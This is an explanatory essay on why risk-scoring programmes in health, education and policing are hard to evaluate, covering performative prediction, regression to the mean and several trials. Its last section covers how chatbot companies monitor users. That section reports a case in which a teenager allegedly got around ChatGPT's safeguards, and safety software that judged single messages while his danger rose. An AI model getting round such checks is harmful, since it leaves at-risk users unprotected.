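The programme would have looked very successful to anyone who saw only the programme group's results. The share of patients with an admission was 38 percentage points lower in the six months after enrolment than in the six months before, but it fell by about as much in the usual-care group. Every patient needed a recent admission to qualify, so the rate before enrolment was 100%. When Finkelstein and colleagues compared the same outcomes with the period 12 to 18 months before the programme, the share with an admission after enrolment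 was 29 points higher, and patients seemed to have got worse.

Finkelstein points out in MIT News' *In health care, does "hotspotting" make patients better?* that health programmes almost by definition start when a person's health is unusually poor or their costs are unusually high. The same problem therefore affects most before-and-after studies of high-risk people.

The trial rules out a fall in readmissions of more than about 6 percentage points, but not a smaller one that might still be worth having. Patients received an average of 7.6 home visits each, but only 28% had both a home visit within five days of leaving hospital and a doctor's appointment within a week, partly because many had no stable home or telephone. Usual care was also improving, because the Coalition was leading a city-wide campaign to get patients to a doctor within a week of discharge.

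In *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial* (2023), Yang, Wiest and colleagues from the Coalition and Kaiser Permanente later looked for a benefit among patients likely to participate fully. They trained a model on the programme group to predict who would engage, then applied it to both groups. Among the fifth of patients most likely to engage, 19% of those in the programme were readmitted within 30 days, compared with 31% of those in usual care. Readmission within 180 days, the original trial's main measure, was 53% in the programme and 66% in usual care, a difference that was not statistically significant.

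This is a reason to run another trial, but weak evidence that the programme worked. Yang and colleagues tested several outcomes in many overlapping subgroups, so a few significant results could easily be due to chance. They also trained their model only on the programme group. It may have ranked programme patients highly if they kept their appointments because they happened to stay well, without selecting usual-care patients in the same way. If the benefit is real, it went to patients with fewer recent admissions, who averaged 2.0 compared with 2.7 for everyone in the trial.

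### Predictions that change the outcome

A calibrated risk score already allows for regression to the mean. In the clinic example, it would predict that 45 of the 150 enrolled patients would be admitted, so the clinic could compare the actual number with 45 instead of 150. But this comparison can also mislead, because acting on a prediction can change the outcome.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes a bank that charges a higher interest rate to customers with a high predicted risk of default. The higher payments then make them more likely to default. A prediction is performative when it changes the outcome it predicts. The change may be unwelcome, as at the bank, or it may be the purpose of the prediction, as when a school tries to prevent a predicted dropout.

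The usual way to judge a model is by its average error on a fixed population. When predictions are performative, the population depends on the model, and the average error becomes

PR(θ) = E[loss(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

θ represents the settings that define the model, Z is a person's characteristics and outcome, and the loss is a penalty for a wrong prediction. D(θ) is the distribution of people and outcomes once an organisation acts on the model. The performative risk, PR(θ), is the model's average loss under the conditions its own use creates. Because θ appears in the loss and the distribution, changing the model changes both its predictions and what happens to people.

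Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, use a navigation app to show how a prediction can change the outcome it predicts. If the app recommends a side road as the fastest route to thousands of drivers leaving a concert, the road fills up and the prediction becomes wrong. A low performative risk means only that predictions match outcomes, and those outcomes may still be terrible.

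### A harmful model that keeps its accuracy

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. To spare some of them the side effects, the hospital builds a model of six-month survival and stops treating patients with a poor forecast. These are mainly patients with fast-growing tumours, which also respond best to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn the treatment from the people who benefited most from it.

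Suppose there are 100 patients with each kind of tumour, and radiotherapy doubles six-month survival from 20% to 40% among those with fast-growing tumours.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Alive at six months, slow-growing | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Alive at six months, fast-growing | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, yet the model's AUC rises because the patients it predicted would do worst now do even worse. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model had improved.

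A calibration check would show that something had changed, since the model predicted 40% survival for fast-growing tumours and only 20% of those patients now survive. But the hospital might respond by retraining the model on the new data. The retrained model would then correctly predict 20%, which would seem to confirm that treating these patients was pointless.

Good calibration before and after launch does not prove that a programme works. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove this for a simple setting in which a hospital that used to treat everybody or nobody starts choosing patients by their predicted outcome. If the model stays calibrated, the hospital has changed treatment only for patients for whom the treatment makes no difference.

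### A helpful model that seems to fail

Suppose a programme flags 100 people who each have a baseline risk of 40%, and its help halves that risk. The model predicted 40 bad outcomes but only 20 occur, so it seems to overstate risk by a factor of two.

Its ranking also seems to get worse. If the other 900 people each have a 10% risk, the flag separates people who have the outcome from those who don't with an AUC of 0.62 without the programme and 0.55 with it. An auditor who saw only these figures might recommend scrapping a programme that had prevented 20 bad outcomes. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that successful prevention could in principle explain a low AUC like that of Epic's first sepsis model, though a model that worked poorly in new hospitals would also have a low AUC.

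A programme that does nothing can also look successful. If the model predicted 40 bad outcomes among 100 flagged people, but their real baseline risk was 20% and the help had no effect, there would be about 20 bad outcomes and the organisation could claim to have prevented half of those predicted. The only way to tell whether the help reduced the risk or the model overestimated it is to find out what happens to similar flagged people who get no help. About 40 in 100 of them will have the outcome if the programme works, and about 20 if it doesn't.

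Wisconsin's students graduated more often than their scores predicted, but for many White students the gap was far larger than the estimated effect of a red label. Crediting the programme with that whole gap would have overstated its effect.

Retraining can undo a programme's success. If the organisation retrains its model on the programme's results, the 100 people who were helped will have a predicted risk of 20%. If the threshold for help is 30%, people like them will no longer get it, and 40 in every 100 will have the outcome. The next model will flag such people again, and the cycle will repeat indefinitely. Perdomo and colleagues show that repeated retraining converges on a stable model if outcomes respond only mildly to changes in the model and the loss function meets certain conditions.

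For example, suppose the amount of help depends on the score, and lowers each person's risk by half the score they were given.

| Model | Predicted risk | Risk after help |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | 20% |
| Retrained once | 20% | 30% |
| Retrained twice | 30% | 25% |
| After many rounds | 26.7% | 26.7% |

The final model is what Perdomo and colleagues call performatively stable, since retraining it changes nothing. Its predictions match the outcomes, but about 27 people in 100 now have the bad outcome, compared with 20 under the original model, whose predictions looked wrong. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that one can always find calibrated predictions efficiently, even when they change the outcome, but warns that such predictions are not always desirable.

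### Why old data hide the risk

A new model can have the same problem before anyone uses it, because its training data include the effects of past interventions. Suppose the people in the old records had a 40% baseline risk, and 70% of them got help that halved it. If those who got help were otherwise like those who did not, the model will predict a risk of 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 20%, or 26%, although the actual risk was 20% with help and 40% without it.

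This can be dangerous when an organisation uses low scores to decide who needs less care. *The risks of risk assessment* (Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of deaths from pneumonia that was meant to identify patients who could safely stay at home. It gave patients with asthma a low risk because doctors had usually given them effective intensive care. Sending them home would have deprived them of the care that kept their risk low. Similarly, British doctors use QRISK3 to decide who should take statins to prevent heart disease, but it does not account for people in its data who started statins later. A person may seem to be at low risk because similar people went on to take the drug.

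Adding treatment to the model as another variable doesn't solve the problem. PREDICT, a New Zealand model based on more than 400,000 people, gives one woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medicine an 11% risk of cardiovascular disease within five years. If a doctor changes only the medicine entry to "no", her predicted risk falls to 8%. The medicine is very unlikely to be harming her. Doctors probably prescribed it to people with a history of high blood pressure, which the model does not include.

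Training only on untreated people has the same flaw, because they differ from treated people in ways the data may not record. Training only on treated people gives little information about what would happen without treatment. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies that predicted outcomes for patients on a heart-lung machine. Every study used only patients who had been on the machine, yet the stated main aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whom to put on it.

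The alternative is prediction under intervention, which estimates a person's risk separately for each available choice. For a choice a, such as taking a drug or not taking it, the quantity is

E[Y(a) | X = x]

A doctor could then tell a patient, "Your risk is 20% without the drug and 16% with it." Benefit-based targeting needs the difference between these two risks, which is the treatment effect, and the patient can use both risks to decide whether the drug is worth taking.

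*A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* (2020) finds two main ways to predict risk under a hypothetical intervention. Researchers can take a treatment's effect from randomised trials and add it to an ordinary risk model, or they can estimate both the risk and the effect from records of routine care. The second method requires data on every important factor that influenced both who got the treatment and how they fared.

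When doctors use a model repeatedly, it can count a treatment's benefit twice, even if the treatment's effect is well estimated. Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, consider a patient whose blood pressure falls from 140 to 130 after she starts taking a drug. At her next visit, an ordinary model with the drug's effect added lowers her estimated risk once because she takes the drug and again because her blood pressure is lower, even though the drug works by lowering blood pressure. If her true risk is 16%, the model might give 14%. They instead keep using her blood pressure from before the treatment. In records of 4 million British patients, this removed the inconsistency without making the model worse at ranking people by risk.

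These methods still depend on assumptions about causes that researchers can't fully check with the data, and according to the scoping review, techniques for validating such models are at an early stage. *From algorithms to action* (2022) argues that many ordinary prediction models, though accurate, will show no benefit in trials. With either kind of model, an organisation needs a trial to find out whether using it improves people's outcomes.

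### Trials that separate the parts

A scoring programme combines a score, a decision and some form of help. Researchers can learn about different parts by choosing what to randomise.

| What researchers randomise | Question the trial answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Which people or sites the organisation scores | Does the whole programme improve outcomes? | Which part worked or failed |
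| Whether staff see the score | Does the score improve decisions and outcomes? | Whether better help would have done more |
| Which flagged people get the intervention | Does the help work for the people the score picks? | Whether staff would have picked them anyway |
| Whether places go by risk or by expected benefit | Which targeting rule works better? | Whether either is better than no programme |

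Randomising whole sites, as the Welsh PRISM trial did with general practices, most closely matches the decision a health system has to make. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomising doctors or other carers, so that some can use the model and others can't. But patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes, so such a trial needs more patients than one that randomises patients individually.

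Regression to the mean can bias the results of a stepped-wedge trial, in which groups start the programme at different times. The Dutch *Hotspotters Project* is a planned trial of this kind in 20 general practices, for patients with problems in several areas of life and at least two episodes of acute care in the previous year. Many of these patients are likely to improve over time whether or not the programme works. Because every patient will have usual care for two to eight months before the programme starts, this improvement could look like an effect of the programme. Analysts can allow for this by comparing patients in practices that have started with patients who enrolled equally long ago in practices that are still waiting.

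Hiding the score from staff in some cases tests whether the information is useful. The Dane County trial did this with a judge, and *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) did it with teams of social workers deciding which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The teams could see a risk score for a random selection of the families in the trial. Children in those families had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, and the overall share of families investigated did not change. A trial of the investigations alone could not have shown that the score was responsible.

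Randomly choosing which flagged people get extra help isolates the effect of that help and tests the model fairly. The people who get no extra help show how often the outcome occurs without it, so a successful programme can't make the predictions look wrong. *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (2025) describes a field trial that uses this approach at a mental health centre. Researchers randomly made some people eligible for extra outreach, then chose people at several levels of predicted risk, not just the highest, so the trial can show at which level outreach helps most.

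When a programme has too few places, someone has to go without help, even though withholding it from people at high risk may seem cruel. *Learning treatment effects while treating those in need* (2024) finds that focusing slightly less on the people at highest risk can give a programme much better evidence about whether it works. *A Causal Machine Learning Framework for Predicting Preventable Hospital Readmissions* (2020) suggests running a further trial, once the help has proved useful, to compare risk-based with benefit-based targeting.

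Trials can mislead when one person's treatment affects another's. A judge who sees scores in half of cases may start to judge the other half differently. Liu and colleagues mention a digital health service that did well in a pilot but not in a larger trial, because its small staff took longer to reach each patient as the number of patients grew. They also warn that staff may pay more attention to a tool while researchers are watching.

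The most common obstacle is size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in risk from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each of two equal groups needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Among the Swedish patients whom OxSATS flagged after self-harm, 1.6% died by suicide within six months. If a new service reduced this by a quarter, to 1.2%, a trial would need about 27,000 flagged patients, split equally between two groups, to detect the difference. Since the tool flags 29% of patients, hospitals would have to score about 92,000. A trial that randomised whether patients were scored at all would need about 145,000, because most patients in both groups would get no extra help, which would make the average difference between the groups smaller. In Camden, where readmission was common, a trial of 800 patients was large enough to detect a fall of about 10 percentage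 points.

These figures assume that everyone accepts the help. If only a third do, and the rest gain nothing, the average effect is a third as large and the trial needs about nine times as many people. Researchers often count a more common outcome than suicide, as the Suicide Prevention Outreach Trial did with self-harm. That makes a trial feasible, but its result applies to suicide only if the help affects both outcomes similarly.

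## Programmes in which risk scoring improved outcomes

Some programmes built on risk scores have improved outcomes, but most evaluations measured the combined effect of the score and the help that followed. For example, extra time with an adviser might have done just as much good for students chosen some other way. An improvement can be attributed to the score only if it occurs when staff are given the score and nothing else changes. Two trials come close to testing this.

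### Trials of the score itself

The child-protection trial by Grimon and Mills gives the cleaner evidence of the two. Children had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries when teams of social workers could see their family's risk score. The teams investigated the same share of families either way, so extra investigations can't explain the result. Unless the result is due to chance, the scores led teams to investigate different families or handle some cases differently. The same teams dealt with both groups, so if they applied what they learned from the scores to everyone, the trial would underestimate the effect. This is a single trial, and teams with a different risk score or different habits might not get the same result.

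The other trial tested AI in Swedish breast cancer screening, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports on about 106,000 women randomised to normal reading or to reading with AI. The AI scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read those with lower scores, and two read those with the highest.

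In a trial, radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. AI also cut their reading workload by 44% in interim results. Finding more cancers does not prove that women are better off, because some cancers found at screening would never have caused harm. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but this difference was not statistically significant, and the trial did not show whether fewer women die.

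Women in both groups had access to the same cancer treatment, so the trial separates the effect of the AI from the effect of treatment. It doesn't fully isolate the risk score, because the AI also marked suspicious areas on the images. Screening is also an unusually favourable case because doctors already have treatments that work. Success depends mainly on knowing who has cancer, much as the umbrella decision depends on knowing whether it will rain.

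### Advising at eleven universities

Monitoring Advising Analytics to Promote Success (MAAPS) gave American students who came from low-income families or whose parents had not been to college an adviser who planned their degree with them and contacted them when an alert suggested trouble. Most advisers started with 150 students or fewer, far fewer than usual. *MAAPS Advising Experiment* (Rossman, Kurzweil and Lewis, 2023) reports a trial that randomly assigned students at 11 large public universities to MAAPS or ordinary advising.

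| Graduated within six years | Students | Ordinary advising | MAAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 universities | 10,037 | 70% | 70% |
| Georgia State University | 964 | 61% | 68% |
| Georgia State, Black students | 418 | 55% | 70% |
| Georgia State, other students | 520 | 68% | 69% |

Across the eleven universities, MAAPS made no difference to graduation overall. Accounts of the programme often give only the gain of 7 percentage points at Georgia State. At the other ten universities combined, the graduation rate was about 1 point lower with MAAPS. At the University of California, Riverside, 80% of MAAPS students had graduated or were still enrolled after six years, compared with 85% of the others.

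If MAAPS had no effect anywhere, there would still be about an 18% chance that at least one of the 11 universities would show a difference in graduation as strong as Georgia State's. But there were reasons to expect a stronger effect at Georgia State. It led the project, already had a central advising office, and made the MAAPS adviser each student's only adviser. At eight other universities, students kept their main adviser, and many preferred to see that adviser instead. A few universities had no working alert system for the first half of the programme. The other ten universities stopped after three years, before most students could have graduated, while Georgia State continued.

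Rossman and colleagues say that Georgia State's advisers contacted students no more often than advisers elsewhere, but had better alerts and support services. This is only weak evidence that the alerts mattered, because the universities differed in many other ways. The gain among Black students is also hard to explain. They had about 10% more contacts with advisers than other students, which seems too small a difference to account for a gain of 15 points among Black students and 1 point among the others.

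The trial randomised the whole package, so it can't show what the risk scores contributed. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) examined what Georgia State's advisers added. It compared students who looked alike in the records available to an algorithm, and tested whether those who got a particular kind of help later had different results from those who didn't. A difference could mean that the adviser knew something the records left out, such as a family crisis. It could also mean that the help worked, so the test can't prove that advisers used extra knowledge.

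Five of the 20 kinds of help passed. Schechtman and colleagues estimate that about two thirds of the advisers' interventions plausibly drew on information the algorithm did not have, and the advisers' notes mention money problems, career plans and personal circumstances. The researchers had no record of the students' past risk scores, so they could not compare the advisers' contribution with the score's. If the advisers' judgement produced much of the gain, a university that buys only the software shouldn't expect the same result.

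### Three routes into READI Chicago

The Rapid Employment and Development Initiative (READI) offered men at high risk of gun violence an 18-month job and cognitive behavioural therapy. Outreach workers who knew the neighbourhoods referred some of the men, a model that used police records identified others, and some were recruited as they left jail or prison. In *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence*, Bhatt, Heller and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 2,456 men to either an offer of a place or a control group.

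The men referred were in extreme danger. The control group had 11 shooting or homicide victimisations per 100 men in 20 months. More than half of the men offered a place started the programme, but the trial's main outcome, an index of serious violence, did not change significantly. Arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 65% among participants, but this fall could be due to chance once the researchers allowed for the number of outcomes they had tested.

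The benefit was clearest among men referred by outreach workers. Their arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 79% and their victimisations by 43%, and both results remained statistically significant after the same adjustment. Men referred by the model showed no comparable sign of benefit. Outreach workers may have picked men who were ready to take a job, which can't be judged from police records.

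Among the men referred by outreach workers, the improvement was concentrated in those with higher predicted risk. This suggests that outreach workers could propose people they think will take part, and a score could help to choose among them. The trial did not randomise men to referral routes, however, so results may differ between routes because of the men themselves and not because of how READI found them. The trial is good evidence about the effect of offering a job and therapy, but only suggestive evidence about the score.

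### Suicide prevention for veterans

REACH VET has flagged more than 130,000 American veterans since 2017, according to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk*. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) acts only on the 0.1% with the highest risk at each facility, so the programme misses most veterans who die by suicide.

When REACH VET flags a veteran, a coordinator tells the veteran's clinician, and VA policy requires a clinician to review the veteran's care and contact the veteran, according to *The Veterans Health Administration REACH VET Program*. Clinicians tried to contact 43% of flagged veterans in March 2017. McCarthy reports in *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention* that by September 2021 they tried to contact 99% and reached 89% of those.

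The VA did not randomise veterans, and a recent suicide attempt raises a person's score, so regression to the mean would distort a simple before-and-after comparison. McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021) adjusted for this in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*. They measured how attempts changed from the six months before a flag to the six months after, and subtracted the change among veterans just below the threshold, who got no outreach. They then subtracted the same difference for 2014 and 2015, before the programme existed, based on whom the model would have flagged.

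| Change in share with a recorded suicide attempt | Top 0.1% of risk | Next 0.2% | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the programme (2014–2015) | −7 points | −3 points | −4 points |
| With the programme (2017–2018) | −10 points | −4 points | −6 points |
| Difference due to the programme | | | −2 points |

In the triple-difference estimate, REACH VET reduced the share of flagged veterans with a recorded suicide attempt by 2 percentage points, or about 800 of the 40,816 people flagged. A before-and-after study would have put the reduction at 10 points.

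After adjustment for age and sex, the estimate rises to 5 points, the figure the VA and others usually quote. Such a large increase is surprising, because veterans' age and sex hardly change from one half-year to the next. It may be due to the different statistical model used for the adjusted figure. The 2-point figure is safer to use.

Even that figure is reliable only if the gap between the two risk groups would have stayed the same without the programme. McCarthy and colleagues checked this in earlier data and found that small but significant differences in trend remained for most outcomes, including attempts. But clinicians who pay more attention to a veteran may record attempts they would otherwise have missed, which would hide some of the benefit.

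There is no sign that the REACH VET programme reduced deaths. Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025) followed a larger group for longer in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*.

| Follow-up | Hazard ratio for suicide with REACH VET (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.18 (0.83 to 1.69) |
| 12 months | 1.25 (0.94 to 1.67) |
| 24 months | 0.92 (0.68 to 1.24) |

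Taken at face value, the 12-month result rules out a fall of more than 6%, while the 24-month result is consistent with a fall of up to 32%. Dent and colleagues calculate that they would need about 1.4 million patients to detect a 10% difference over a year. They also point out that people who die by suicide tend to be older, are more often men and use more lethal methods than people who survive an attempt, so a programme could prevent attempts without preventing many deaths. The National Institute of Mental Health, which helped develop the model, nevertheless called the programme "effective" in the title of its summary of the 2021 results.

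The evaluation tested the score and the outreach together. To isolate the score's effect, the VA would have to give the same outreach to veterans whom clinicians had chosen without the score.

### How REACH VET scored women

The Fuller Project's *V.A. Uses a Suicide Prevention Algorithm To Decide Who Gets Extra Help* (2024) found that the VA's model raised the scores of men who were divorced or widowed but had no similar term for any group of women. The model also left out violence by a partner and military sexual trauma, both of which are linked to suicide among women veterans. About one in three women and one in 50 men report military sexual trauma to the VA. Matthew Miller, who directs the VA's suicide prevention work, replied that the agency had considered military sexual trauma but that other variables predicted suicide better.

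Women are only about 9% of the VA's patients, which weakens that reply, because a variable can matter a great deal for women and still barely improve a model's accuracy across all patients. A better test is how well the model ranks women against other women. The VA declined to give The Fuller Project data on the veterans it had flagged.

Women made up 7% of flagged veterans in 2017 and 2018, which is not obviously too few, since men have a higher suicide rate. But the model could still have flagged the wrong women. Government Executive (2024) reported that the advocacy group Disabled American Veterans recommended adding both kinds of violence to the model. The VA added them in a new version in June 2025, and also removed race and ethnicity. The favourable results on suicide attempts come from the old version.

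### Two comparisons that may mislead

*Stabilising Learner Trajectories*, by Susnjak, Bakhshov and Mathrani (2025), evaluates a support service at Massey University in New Zealand. Each day, a model with an AUC of 0.89 estimates every student's chance of completing their degree. Staff use the estimate to help decide whom to email, text or phone. The researchers compared 1,859 students who got support with unsupported students on the same degree who had similar grades, circumstances and predicted chances of completion. Supported students failed 0.78 fewer courses that year (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 1.34).

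Such a comparison can overstate the benefit of support, because some unsupported students may have already given up without telling the university and will fail everything. The researchers tried to exclude these students by matching closely on the predicted chance of success in the month before support began. That chance drops when a student stops using the online course pages. They also calculated that the result would hold even if a hidden factor multiplied a student's odds of getting support by 2.5.

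Another result suggests that the groups still differed. By the end of the same year, supported students had failed 3.6 fewer courses over their whole time at university (1.9 to 5.3). Only 0.78 of that difference arose during the year of support, so the other 2.8 would have to come from earlier years. Phone calls could not have changed results from before they began, and only 78 of the students got support in more than one year. Either the matching left a large difference between the groups or the statistical model created one, and the same problem may have inflated the one-year result.

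Even without this problem, the study would measure the value of the support, not the score, because both groups had similar scores. Susnjak and colleagues cite a better test of support, a large trial that randomly chose which students with a predicted 31–40% chance of completing would get a motivational message or call. Significantly more of those contacted stayed on.

An American insurer had nurses phone some heart failure patients because a model predicted they would soon be in hospital, and others whom it had found in its usual ways. The nurses offered both groups the same help and did not know which patients the model had chosen. To isolate the effect of the risk score, *On the Impact of Predictive Analytics–Driven Disease Management Interventions* (2022) compared 1,592 patients from each group, matched on age, sex and current illness. In the next year, those chosen by the model were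 about 4 percentage points less likely to visit an emergency department, although the model had predicted worse outcomes for them. Total spending did not differ significantly.

The matching seems to have failed in the study's comparison of patients who got calls with patients who did not. Patients who got calls cost the insurer over $27,000 each that year, while the matched patients who got no calls cost $15,000 to $18,000. A nurse's phone calls are unlikely to add $9,000 to a patient's bills, so the patients who got calls were probably sicker in ways the records did not show. If so, the two groups who got calls may also have differed from each other.

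### Successes and failures compared

Liu and colleagues attribute the mixed record of these systems to the institutions that use them. Five features might explain why some programmes did better: help that already worked, quick action on the score, enough staff, new information, and a label that did little harm. The table compares four of the more successful programmes with five failures on these features, though several entries are debatable.

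| Programme | Help known to work | Quick action | Enough staff | New information | Harmless label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish mammography | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Child-protection scores | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Yes | No |
| MAAPS at Georgia State | Partly | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Mostly |
| REACH VET | Partly | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Mostly |
| Wisconsin dropout labels | No | Unclear | Unclear | Little | Unclear |
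| PRISM in Wales | No | Rarely | No | Unclear | Mostly |
| First kidney alert trial | Partly | Yes | Unclear | Some | Unclear |
| Camden hotspotting | No | Partly | Yes | Unclear | Mostly |
| Chicago police list | No | Partly | No | Some | No |

The case for effective help is the strongest, partly because no score can improve outcomes if the help does nothing. Cancer treatment worked long before AI was used to read mammograms, and trials had found that safety planning and follow-up calls reduce suicide attempts. Nobody had comparable evidence for a police visit. But a planner can't always tell in advance what will work. Georgia State's advising had a record of success before the MAAPS trial, but a version of it achieved nothing at ten other universities. In the Suicide Prevention Outreach Trial, skills taken from an effective therapy may have done harm.

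The idea that risk scores help by providing new information also has good support, although from few studies. In the child-protection trial, the two groups of families differed only in the information available, and outcomes improved. In Wisconsin, school data predicted much of what the individual scores did, and the labels had no clear effect. REACH VET fits this explanation less well. Flagged veterans' psychiatric admissions fell by an average of 0.77 after the flag, so they must have averaged at least 0.77 in the previous six months. Clinicians almost certainly knew that many of these veterans were ill. If the programme helped, it may have been by getting someone to phone a patient the VA already knew about. In that case, a simple rule based on recent admissions might work nearly as well as the model.

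Quick action on a risk score seems necessary but not sufficient to improve outcomes. Radiologists and social workers used the score while making the decision it was meant to inform, and VA clinicians had to respond to it, whereas most Welsh practices looked at their scores for a few weeks and then stopped. Yet the kidney alerts appeared just when a doctor could order treatment, and patients did no better. None of these trials randomised how quickly staff responded, so the evidence that speed matters comes from comparisons between very different programmes and from simulations such as Stanford's.

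Similarly, money for staff helps only if they have something useful to do. Six of the MAAPS universities lost advisers or other staff by the end of the second year, which left the remaining advisers with far more students than planned. That could explain some of the disappointing results, but so could the weak alerts and the confusion over who a student's adviser was. Camden had enough staff to visit patients at home repeatedly, but those patients were readmitted as often as everyone else. Swedish screening took less of radiologists' time than before.

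The evidence is weakest for the idea that these programmes worked because being wrongly labelled high-risk did little harm. The child-protection scores reduced injuries, even though an investigation for child abuse is far more frightening than the anxious days and second test that may follow a false alarm in mammography, or the unnecessary phone call that may follow one in REACH VET. In Chicago, the police used the list to look for suspects, but the evidence that this did harm rests on nine arrests.

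## AI companies that score their users for risk

Companies that run chatbots use software to look for users who may be suicidal, violent, building weapons or underage. When the software flags a user, the response can range from a hotline number to a police visit. These companies score more people than any hospital or police force, and most of their flags lead to much less help than a phone call from a nurse would provide.

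### What the companies look for

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI said it trains ChatGPT to direct people who mention suicide to a crisis line. When its software detects a user planning to harm others, a small team reviews the conversation and can ban the account. If the reviewers see an imminent threat of serious physical harm to someone else, OpenAI may tell the police. At the time, it did not report users who might harm themselves, citing their privacy. It was also considering letting users name a trusted contact for it to alert.

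In September 2025 OpenAI announced it would switch some distressed users to a slower model that follows its safety rules more reliably. It also let parents link their account to a teenager's. If reviewers see signs of acute distress, the parents get an email, a text and a phone alert. OpenAI accepted it would sometimes worry parents needlessly, but thought this better than staying silent.

OpenAI began estimating ChatGPT users' ages in January 2026 from signals such as the age of the account and the times of day when it is active. Users classified as minors get a restricted version, and an adult who is misclassified can correct the mistake by submitting a selfie.

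In *Protecting the well-being of our users* (December 2025), Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, said its software scans conversations for signs of suicide risk and shows a banner with local crisis lines. Anthropic requires users to be adults and closes accounts that it confirms belong to minors. Since May 2025, it has also run software on some models to block answers that could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

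| Sign | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide or self-harm | Crisis line, change of model, notice to a linked parent | Banner with crisis lines |
| Violence against others | Human review, ban, report to police | Human review, ban, report to police |
| User under 18 | Restricted version | Human review, account closed |

### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people, six of them at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI had flagged and banned her ChatGPT account the previous June but had not told the police. According to TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary*, the account contained conversations about gun violence that did not meet OpenAI's threshold for a referral to the police. The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees had discussed the account and that some wanted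 to alert the Canadian police.

OpenAI acknowledges that it flagged and banned the shooter and decided not to report her. British Columbia alleges in a lawsuit that the company could have prevented the shooting. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, writes that the shooter relied heavily on ChatGPT to plan the attack, but this is a journalist's summary, not a court's finding.

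Later that month OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had loosened its referral rules, which no longer require a user to mention a target, a method and a time. It said it would have reported this account under the new rules. It had also discovered that she had opened a second account after the ban.

OpenAI detected the risk, but no one acted on it because the case fell below the threshold for a referral to police. A referral might not have prevented the shooting. Police said they had already visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns, and had once seized guns and later returned them. A report from OpenAI would have given them new information about someone they already knew. It is impossible to say whether they would have found grounds to do more eight months before the attack.

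### The Raine complaint

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that its systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 181 of them with a score above 50% and 23 with a score above 90%. They also allege that flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April, but that no flag ended a conversation or led anyone to contact them.

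OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In its reply to the court in November 2025, it said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had been at risk for years, and that he had broken its terms of use by getting around its safeguards.

Both sides' figures could be correct. If so, ChatGPT gave one boy the standard response more than 100 times while his messages became more alarming. The rising weekly count described in the complaint was better evidence of danger than any single score, but software that judges one message at a time can't respond to a trend. On the day the parents sued, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

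The case also differs from Wisconsin's dropout labels, which gave schools little information they didn't already have. According to the complaint, Adam's parents did not know how much danger he was in, so an alert could have given them new information. OpenAI introduced parental alerts five months after he died, and they work only if a parent and a teenager have linked their accounts.

### Anthropic's reports to the police

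Anthropic has been readier to call the police, at least in the cases that have become public. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two of them. On a Friday afternoon in August 2026, a user told Claude he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic banned him and told the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday. He said he had been joking, and by 4 September the police had not arrested him.

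In the second case, a woman in Florida wrote to Claude early on 26 September that she would "shoot up" the county sheriff's office. The next night she wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, a human reviewer judged the threat credible, and the company told the police, who arrested her at home. She told investigators that she used Claude as a diary.

She faces a felony charge of making a written threat. According to TechSpot, the Florida law applies only to threats made in a way that lets another person see them, so her lawyers could argue that a message to a chatbot doesn't qualify. The charge alone does not show that she meant to attack anyone.

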